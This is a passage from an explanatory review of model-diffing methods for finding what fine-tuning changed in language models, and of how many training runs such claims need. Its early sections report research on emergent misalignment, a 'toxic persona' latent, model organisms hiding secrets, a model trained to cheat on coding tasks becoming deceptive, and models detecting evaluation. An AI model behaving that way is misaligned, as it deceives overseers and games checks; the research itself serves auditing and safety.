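Ten latents had especially strong effects. The strongest, which the team called the "toxic persona" latent, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, while subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in this latent alone separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Several of the others relate to sarcasm. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned about many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice would strengthen the malicious characters, because they make bad advice more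 likely, and these characters also behave badly in other ways.

OpenAI's follow-up post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the latents whose activations fell. The one that fell most, compared with the control models, is normally very active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models and left fewer than 1% of their answers incoherent. Many of the latents that could restore good behaviour had only a limited ability to misalign the original model when suppressed. The post therefore describes them as protective, and the toxic persona latent and others like it as active causes. A search only for features that fine-tuning added would have missed the protective latents.

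Control models also help to remove irrelevant changes. Suppose fine-tuning on bad medical advice raises the average activation of a latent for medical terms from 0.1 to 0.6 and that of a latent for sarcasm from 0.1 to 0.4. The medical latent changed more, but if fine-tuning on good medical advice also raises it to 0.6 and leaves the sarcasm latent at 0.1, subtracting the good-advice model's activations from the bad-advice model's gives 0 for the medical latent and 0.3 for the sarcasm latent. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a comparison designed so that changes due only to the subject matter cancel out this way.

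Comparing the internals of a model and its fine-tuned version may reveal a problem before the usual questions do. When only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the toxic persona latent was already more active, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Such a score can be misleading. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4o models trained on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when a prompt asked them to format the answer like Python code. The latent's activity may have reflected misalignment that ordinary questions didn't bring out, but the two teams used different models and data, so this would need to be tested directly.

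### Subtracting weights

Activation differences depend on which prompts the researcher chooses. The difference between two models' weights doesn't, but it may consist of billions of numbers with no obvious meaning. It is easier to analyse if the researchers fine-tuned the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper method that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a small addition to them:

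W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

Here B has r columns, A has r rows, and α controls the size of the addition. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, but with r = 8 the matrices B and A contain only 65,536 between them. The number r is called the rank. The product BA is equal to a sum of at most r simple updates, which a standard calculation, singular value decomposition, puts in order of size:

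BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The first update adds the direction u₁ to the layer's output in proportion to how strongly the input points in the direction v₁. σ₁ sets the strength of this effect.

Nief and colleagues used this to study subliminal learning in a Qwen model. At ranks below 64, the first update alone recovered most of the student's new preference for every animal they tested. They also switched the LoRA addition on and off at individual tokens, which is possible because the rest of the model is identical to the base model. The model's default instructions begin by identifying it as Qwen. Switching the addition on only at the word "Qwen" produced most of the preference for cats or eagles, while switching it on everywhere else produced very little.

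The learned preference depended on the prompt. A student that learned a preference for wolves with the default instructions mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with those instructions and in 12.9% without any. A researcher who compared activations only on prompts without the instructions might have concluded that fine-tuning had changed very little.

Subliminal learning does not require LoRA in every model, since Tang and colleagues found it after fine-tuning all the weights of Pythia-160M. But LoRA rank clearly matters in the models Nief and colleagues tested. The effect was usually strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights, so they conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA.

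### How a crosscoder can make old features look new

An SAE trained on the original model may have no latent for a feature that fine-tuning created. A crosscoder trained on both models avoids this problem. A latent in the crosscoder appears to be new if its relative decoder norm is close to 1. But Minder and colleagues (2025) showed that the penalty in the original crosscoder can produce this pattern for features that both models have, through two problems that Kassem and colleagues call shrinkage and latent decoupling.

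A simplified calculation shows how shrinkage works. Suppose a model's activations contain an amount c of some feature, and the latent contributes an amount u to the reconstruction. With a penalty of strength λ, training minimises

(c − u)² + λu

If a model contains an amount c of the feature, the best value of the latent's contribution u to that model's reconstruction is c − λ/2, or zero if c is smaller than λ/2, where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose λ is 1, and c is 0.4 in the base model and 0.8 in the fine-tuned one. The latent then contributes 0 to the first reconstruction and 0.3 to the second. Fine-tuning only doubled the feature, but the relative decoder norm is 0.3/(0 + 0.3) = 1, the same as for a new feature. Without the penalty, it would be 0.8/(0.4 + 0.8) = 0.67.

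In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared feature with a separate latent for each model. The penalty does little to prevent this. If a shared latent has an activation of 1 and decoder directions of length 2 in both models, its penalty is 1 × (2 + 2) = 4. Two separate latents, each with the same activation and one of those directions, have a total penalty of 2 + 2 = 4. With separate latents, the researcher would see one feature vanish during fine-tuning and another appear, even though the shared feature had not changed.

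Minder and colleagues' correction replaces the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps the largest latent activations in each batch and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK doesn't penalise the size of the kept latents' contributions, so it doesn't shrink them. It also discourages splitting a feature into two latents, because they would take up two of the limited places when a shared latent would need only one.

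Even with this correction, a latent that looks new does not necessarily reflect a new ability. Kassem and colleagues added the directions of such latents to the original models, and some of those models then behaved like their fine-tuned versions. In those cases, fine-tuning seems to have made the model use a direction that could already produce the behaviour.

### Finding small differences

BatchTopK can also miss real differences. Its limited places go to the latents with the largest activations, which tend to represent features that both models use often. A narrow change may affect few tokens and contribute little to the reconstruction, even if it strongly affects behaviour. Kassem and colleagues designed the Delta-Crosscoder to find such changes. It reserves 20% of its latents for shared features and the rest for differences, and it gives the two groups separate limits on how many can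 be active. It also adds a term to the training objective:

L_Δ = ‖Δ − (W_ft − W_base) z_Δ‖²

Here Δ is the fine-tuned model's activations minus the base model's, W_ft and W_base are the two decoders for the non-shared latents, and z_Δ contains the activations of those latents. This term excludes the shared latents, so only the non-shared ones can account for the difference between the models. For part of the training text, Kassem and colleagues used answers written by each model and ran them through both models. Answers by the fine-tuned model are more likely to involve what fine-tuning changed.

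Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten "model organisms", models that researchers had fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity. Some had been taught a falsehood, such as that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. One gave hints about a secret word without revealing it, several were misaligned, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on numbers. For each model, they took the three non-shared latents that seemed most specific to the fine-tuned version. They counted a success if steering with a latent and reading the texts that activated it both pointed to the peculiarity.

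The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. Designated Shared Features, an earlier method that forces some latents to have the same direction in both models, succeeded on six, and an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder with up to 400 active latents succeeded on four.

The result for the model that liked cats is less clear than some of the other successes. Steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, and steering the base model made it talk more about animals in general. The evidence that the latent was relevant came mainly from direct questions about favourite animals and from the texts that activated it, which contained lists of numbers and references to cats. The crosscoders' training text also normally included the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor might not have, but Kassem and colleagues report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

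Kassem and colleagues describe these results as a false-positive rate of 0%, compared with 40% for Designated Shared Features, but the figures are miss rates, meaning how often a method failed to find a known change. Their comparison of two identical copies of Llama is a more relevant test for false positives. The relative decoder norms of the non-shared latents all lay between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked specific to one copy. This is an easy test, though, because identical copies have identical activations on the same text. A harder test would compare a base model with a variant fine-tuned on harmless data, such as the secure code, to see whether the method reports a worrying difference where there is none.

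### Models without a common ancestor

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extended the method to models that different companies had trained separately. The neurons and tokens of such models do not correspond, so the researchers first matched the pieces of text that the tokens cover. The crosscoder then learned how the two sets of activations relate. Their version, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, divides its latents into one group for each model and a shared group. A latent in one model's group has a decoder direction of exactly zero for the other model.

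Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the method on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models. It recovered more of these exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or Designated Shared Features, but it usually produced more false positives, many of them shared concepts that it wrongly assigned to one model. They think the extra false positives are acceptable in a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

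Comparing two real models, researchers found a latent in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that controls how closely its answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes it assert American superiority. In another pair, they found a latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls whether it refuses to reproduce copyrighted text.

The crosscoder always assigns some latents to a single model by design, so Jiralerspong and Bricken checked exclusivity in another way. They trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a latent's direction, and steered both models with the result in their own activation spaces. They counted a latent as exclusive if an AI judge rated the resulting behaviours as very different. The dedicated latents did better on this test than the most one-sided latents of an ordinary crosscoder.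 But the map can be wrong for a rare feature, so a failed transfer doesn't prove that the other model lacks it.

The cause of a difference is also much harder to identify when the two models have no common ancestor. A latent that only Llama has could come from its architecture, data, training method or seed, but a difference between the secure and insecure variants of GPT-4o can come only from the fine-tuning data or from chance.

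### Are the test models too easy?

Minder and colleagues (2025) argued that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activations that are unusually easy to read. If every training example is about one subject, such as baking or bad financial advice, each may push the model in a similar direction, and the combined change can show up even on unrelated text. Ordinary training covers thousands of subjects, so its effects may be much harder to separate. Methods that work on narrowly fine-tuned research models ("model organisms") may therefore fail on the models people use.

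The comparison with Minder and colleagues' own method supports this concern. Their Activation Difference Lens uses the differences in activations directly, without learning a dictionary, and an AI agent then questions the model to refine its guesses. In Kassem and colleagues' tests, it identified the purpose of fine-tuning about as well as the Delta-Crosscoder for misalignment, false beliefs and the secret word, and better for the preference learned from numbers. If simple subtraction works this well on the test models, they can't show whether more elaborate methods would do better on a harder problem.

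Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues acknowledge similar limits. They already knew what kind of behaviour they were looking for, had prompts that elicited it, and could easily recognise it in the model's answers. Their fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so they expected misalignment to be among the most noticeable changes.

Two of their results suggest the method may not depend entirely on these advantages. When they repeated the first step using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts designed to elicit misalignment, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the 100 that increased most. They also examined a model trained to cheat on real programming tasks. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it was more deceptive than before training, and the toxic persona latent was more active. A researcher would still have had to pick out that latent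 from many others and recognise its importance.

Commercial models are a more realistic test because their developers train them on many tasks after the initial training on text, and nobody plants a single peculiarity for researchers to find. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used model diffing in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its 2025 report on the model's abilities and safety. Anthropic compared the model at different stages of training to track how behaviours emerged that suggest a model can tell when someone is testing it.

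This shows that a developer found the method useful outside deliberately altered models. The result is harder for others to check because they can't download Anthropic's checkpoints. Tracking a known kind of behaviour is also easier than discovering an unexpected one. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest, but only as a hypothetical, that model diffing could have revealed before release that the April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI could test this idea by giving the versions from before and after the update to analysts who don't know what went wrong, along with pairs from updates that caused no problems.

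## How many training runs does a claim need, and what if there is only one?

The number of training runs a researcher needs depends on what her claim is about. If it is about one network, that network is enough. If it is about a training recipe (the architecture, data and settings), she needs several networks trained with that recipe. If it is about neural networks in general, she needs networks trained with several recipes.

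### One network, one recipe or networks in general

"GPT-2 small finds the right name by discarding the repeated one" could be a claim about the file OpenAI published, about any network trained the same way, or about language models in general. Wang and colleagues' experiments on the published file directly support only the first claim.

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) show how much a result can depend on the random seed. They trained the language model BERT 25 times, with new initial weights and a new data order each time. On top of each finished network, they trained a small classifier to decide whom a pronoun refers to. Across 60 occupations, they then measured the correlation between the classifier's tendency to link a job with "he" or "she" and official statistics on the job's gender balance. The correlation averaged 0.42 but ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7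 across seeds, while accuracy hardly varied. A researcher with only one of these networks might have called the training recipe almost unbiased or strongly biased, depending on the seed.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that researchers often choose what to study without realizing it. A researcher who averages a result over seeds treats the details that differ between seeds as noise that the explanation need not cover. Most circuit studies examine one network, often at one checkpoint, so researchers can't tell which details of their findings are noise. Biderman and colleagues give the example of heads, studied by Rivière and Trott, that help a network choose between the meanings of a word. The most important heads are in different layers depending on the seed, so a general account of the mechanism should not depend on a layer number.

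They make a similar point about data attribution, which looks for the training examples responsible for a behaviour. One method might estimate the effect of removing an example, reshuffling the rest and training again. Another might estimate how much the example affected the existing network, given when it appeared in training. Examples have more influence late in training, so one that happened to come last could be important to this network but unimportant on average across runs.

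An auditor has good reason to care about one particular network. Suppose a company deploys the BERT network with a correlation of 0.7. The recipe's average of 0.42 doesn't make that network any less biased, and neither would 24 better networks. The auditor therefore has to find out details that differ between seeds. Biderman and colleagues accept that explaining one model's output is useful for product assurance and legal compliance, though they consider it scientifically limited.

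An audit of one deployed network doesn't need a second training run. The auditor still has to vary her prompts, her methods and the random seeds of her tools, because these can change the result even on one network. Other runs could suggest which problems to look for, but she would have to check for them in the deployed network. Her findings stop being reliable if the company retrains the network, even with the same recipe.

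### The number of runs

Suppose a mechanism forms in a fraction p of all runs with a given recipe. If the runs are independent, the probability that it forms in all n runs a researcher examines is pⁿ. If that probability is below 5% for some value of p, finding the mechanism every time would be surprising, so she can reject that value. The one-sided 95% lower bound on p is therefore

p_low = 0.05^(1/n)

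| Runs examined, all with the mechanism | Lower bound on its frequency |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 25 | 0.89 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

If a researcher finds a mechanism in the only run she has, she can rule out only that it forms in fewer than 5% of runs. If she finds it in five runs out of five, it could still be missing from almost half of all runs. To claim that it forms in at least 95% of runs, she needs 59 runs without an exception. Ten runs without an exception give a lower bound of 74%, and a single exception among the ten reduces it to 61%.

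These are lower bounds, not best guesses, and other evidence can justify more confidence. For example, the mathematics of modular addition helps explain why networks trained on it use similar methods. The calculation also assumes that the researcher decided what to look for before she examined the runs. If she discovered the mechanism in the first of five networks, that network could not have failed the test, so only the other four count and the lower bound is 0.47.

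A few runs can easily miss a rare exception. If 10% of runs lack a mechanism, all five runs in a random sample will have it 59% of the time. Two of the ten PolyPythias runs at the largest model size were outliers, and a researcher who picked five of those ten at random would miss both 22% of the time.

For a claim about networks in general, n is the number of training recipes, so fifty seeds of GPT-2 small count as one. The formula is only a rough guide here, because researchers don't choose recipes at random from a well-defined population.

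When a claim is about the size of an effect, the number of runs it needs depends on how much the effect varies between runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether language models improve if they first train on artificial sequences. Its main experiments used one run per configuration because of the cost. In a check with three seeds, the average gain on practical tasks was 1.7 to 1.9 percentage points with every seed, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. One run would have been enough to see the practical gain, but not to tell whether the training helped with grammar.

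### Why more prompts do not replace more runs

A researcher with one network can easily test it on thousands of prompts, but they all share the same weights. Suppose she tests n networks on m prompts each, with different prompts for each network. The variance of her average result is

σ_run²/n + σ_prompt²/(nm)

where σ_run is the standard deviation between training runs and σ_prompt the standard deviation between prompts. If these are 0.2 and 0.5, one network and 100 prompts give a standard error of 0.206. Using 10,000 prompts reduces it only to 0.200, because the first term stays the same. Four networks with 100 prompts each reduce it to 0.103.

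Sellam and colleagues take both kinds of variation into account with a procedure they call the Multi-Bootstrap:

1. Draw a random sample of the trained networks, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw a sample of the test examples in the same way.
3. Calculate the average result for these networks and examples.
4. Repeat many times, and use the spread of the averages as the measure of uncertainty.

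They used it to compare two ways of reducing gender bias with text in which they had randomly swapped "he" and "she". The first was to train the existing networks further on this text, and the second was to train new networks on it from the start. The correlation with job statistics was 0.256 for the first method and 0.192 for the second. The difference looked convincing when they resampled only the networks (p = 0.005), but p was 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations and 0.132 when they resampled both. Even with 25 networks for each method, they could not conclude that training from the start was better.

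Comparing each network with a modified copy of itself can make better use of a limited number of runs. The further training lowered the correlation by an average of 0.162 (p = 0.001), even though the correlation varied widely between the original networks. Each network served as its own control, which cancelled out much of the variation between seeds.

Checkpoints from one run are not independent, because they share their initial weights and most of their training. They can still help estimate some kinds of variation. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained ten 1-billion-weight models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. They found that benchmarks whose scores varied more over the last checkpoints of a run also varied more across initial weights (R² = 0.82) and data orders (R² = 0.86). A developer can therefore use one run to see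 which benchmark scores are unreliable, but the variation in scores doesn't show whether a particular circuit would form in another run.

### A case where three seeds gave three answers

Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, trained small language models on lists of statements in which a later statement could replace an earlier one. For example, a list might say three times that Anna's city is Rome and then once that it is Oslo. The correct answer is "Oslo", which is both the most recent value and the rarest. These two values were always the same in the training data, so a model could answer correctly by using either rule.

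To separate the two rules, Liao and Liang changed all but the first "Rome" to "Oslo". Rome then appears once and Oslo three times, but Oslo is still the most recent value and so the correct answer. If the model shifts towards Rome after the change, that would suggest it is more likely to choose rare values, while a shift towards Oslo would suggest it is more likely to choose repeated ones. They reported the share of 400 test documents in which the model shifted towards the rarer value.

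The experiment had 25 conditions, which differed in how often the old value appeared and how far the update was from the question, with three seeds for each. All 75 models were at least 99.9% accurate, but in 13 conditions the share of cases in which the model moved towards the rarer value varied by more than 0.3 between seeds. In eight conditions, the model usually moved towards the rarer value with some seeds but not with others. In the most extreme condition, the shares were 0.098, 0.477 and 0.977.

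The standard error from testing 400 documents was at most 0.025, so the first model alone would have given a researcher overwhelming statistical evidence for one conclusion, and the third alone for the opposite one. Testing more documents would only have made her more confident. When Liao and Liang retrained a model with the same seed, its training error was identical at all 88 steps they compared, so hardware rounding was not the cause either.

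Checkpoints could be misleading too. In one run, the share was between 0.23 and 0.36 from step 6,000 to step 10,000, then rose to 0.86 by step 12,000, while accuracy stayed at 100%.

Some findings did recur. The more often the old value appeared, the earlier the models learned to look up the right entry. With three appearances, learning this took an average of 4,220 to 6,100 steps, depending on the seed, compared with 740 to 1,180 with eight.

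Liao and Liang attribute the difference to what the training data can determine. Both rules give the right answer on every training document, so the data don't favor either, and the seed affects which one a model follows. But the data do affect how quickly a model learns to find the answer. Some of the disagreement between seeds may instead come from stopping training too early, since doubling its length changed the share by as much as 0.55. And with only three seeds, the lower bound on how often a new run would agree is at most 0.37, even in the 17 conditions where all three agreed on the direction.

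### Cost and access

Each BERT run took Sellam and colleagues 4.5 days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. At that rate, 59 runs would take almost nine months on the same chips, and BERT is tiny by current standards. The computation needed for training grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens. A network with 7 billion weights trained on 210 billion tokens therefore needs about 12 times as much as the largest PolyPythias model, which has 410 million weights and trained on 300 billion tokens.

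A few groups have published sets of repeated runs. Van der Wal and colleagues compare PolyPythias with several earlier sets, including Stanford's GPT-2 models. *DataDecide* (2025) trained models on 25 collections of text to see whether results from small models can predict which collection is best for training a larger model.

| Set | Number of weights | Repeated runs | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
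| MultiBERTs | 110 million | 25 | 28 extra for each of five runs |
| Stanford GPT-2 | 124 and 355 million | 5 per size | 600 per run |
| PolyPythias | 14 to 410 million (five sizes) | 10 per size | 154 per run |
| *DataDecide* | 4 million to 1 billion (14 sizes) | 3 seeds for small models | Over 30,000 in total |
| *Signal and Noise* | 1 billion | 10 initial weights, 10 data orders | Throughout training |
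| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 10 | 21 per run, not public |

The main public sets of runs with different seeds stop at about 1 billion weights. The ten Llama runs that Madaan and colleagues described in 2024 are much larger, but outsiders can't use them. Larger open models usually come from a single run. Pythia models have up to 12 billion weights, and OLMo 2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, have up to 32 billion. Researchers can follow these models through training, but they can't compare seeds at the largest sizes.

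Outsiders have even less access to frontier models. Some companies publish the final weights of a large model, which allows exact-copy experiments on one network. Others offer their best models only through their own servers, so outsiders can't examine the weights, earlier checkpoints or any repeated runs the company may have made.

Researchers should also check published runs for problems. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) left out seed 21 of Stanford's GPT-2 models because the medium-sized model with that seed had a known problem, so four of the five seeds remained. Tang and colleagues found that some PolyPythias controls were supposed to have different initial weights but did not. Comparing the checkpoints from before the first training step would reveal this kind of error.

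### Substitutes for full runs

If a large run is too expensive to repeat, a researcher can repeat a smaller one. Van der Wal and colleagues found that measures of the linguistic information inside their models followed very similar paths during training at all five sizes, with average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. But both outliers occurred at the largest size, and none of the 40 smaller runs resembled them. Small replicates miss variation that appears only in large networks. They can also exaggerate the differences between seeds, since Fehlauer and colleagues found that predictions from different seeds became more alike late in training only in larger models.

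Heineman and colleagues used models with up to 750 million weights to predict which collections of text would be better for training a model with 1 billion. The predictions were more reliable on benchmarks where the differences between collections were large compared with the variation between checkpoints. This ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in reliability. The same approach might help with interpretability measurements, but the study tested only benchmark scores, and a model with 1 billion weights is far smaller than frontier models.

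Branching from a late checkpoint keeps the network at full size. A branch that starts 90% of the way through training takes a tenth of the compute of a full run, so ten branches take as much as one new network. But all ten inherit any circuit that formed before the split. Comparing them can show whether the circuit survives different data late in training, but not whether it would form again.

Repeated fine-tuning takes even less compute, but it misses all the variation between base models. Sellam and colleagues measured that variation by training five pronoun classifiers on each of their 25 networks. The classifier's seed caused some of the variation in gender bias, but much of it came from the underlying network. They therefore average the five results for each network before comparing networks, so that the 125 classifiers count as 25 independent runs. If a claim is only about what fine-tuning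 does to one base model, such as GPT-4.1, the right test is to repeat the fine-tuning on that model rather than on a new one.

A researcher with only one run can also check whether the training data favour the mechanism she found over plausible alternatives. If two rules give the same answers on all the training data, as in Liao and Liang's experiment, another seed might follow the other rule. If the data clearly favour one rule, she has more reason to expect it to recur. Liao and Liang did not test this case, because the two rules agreed in all 25 of their conditions. Knowing which rules always agree is also much harder in natural text.
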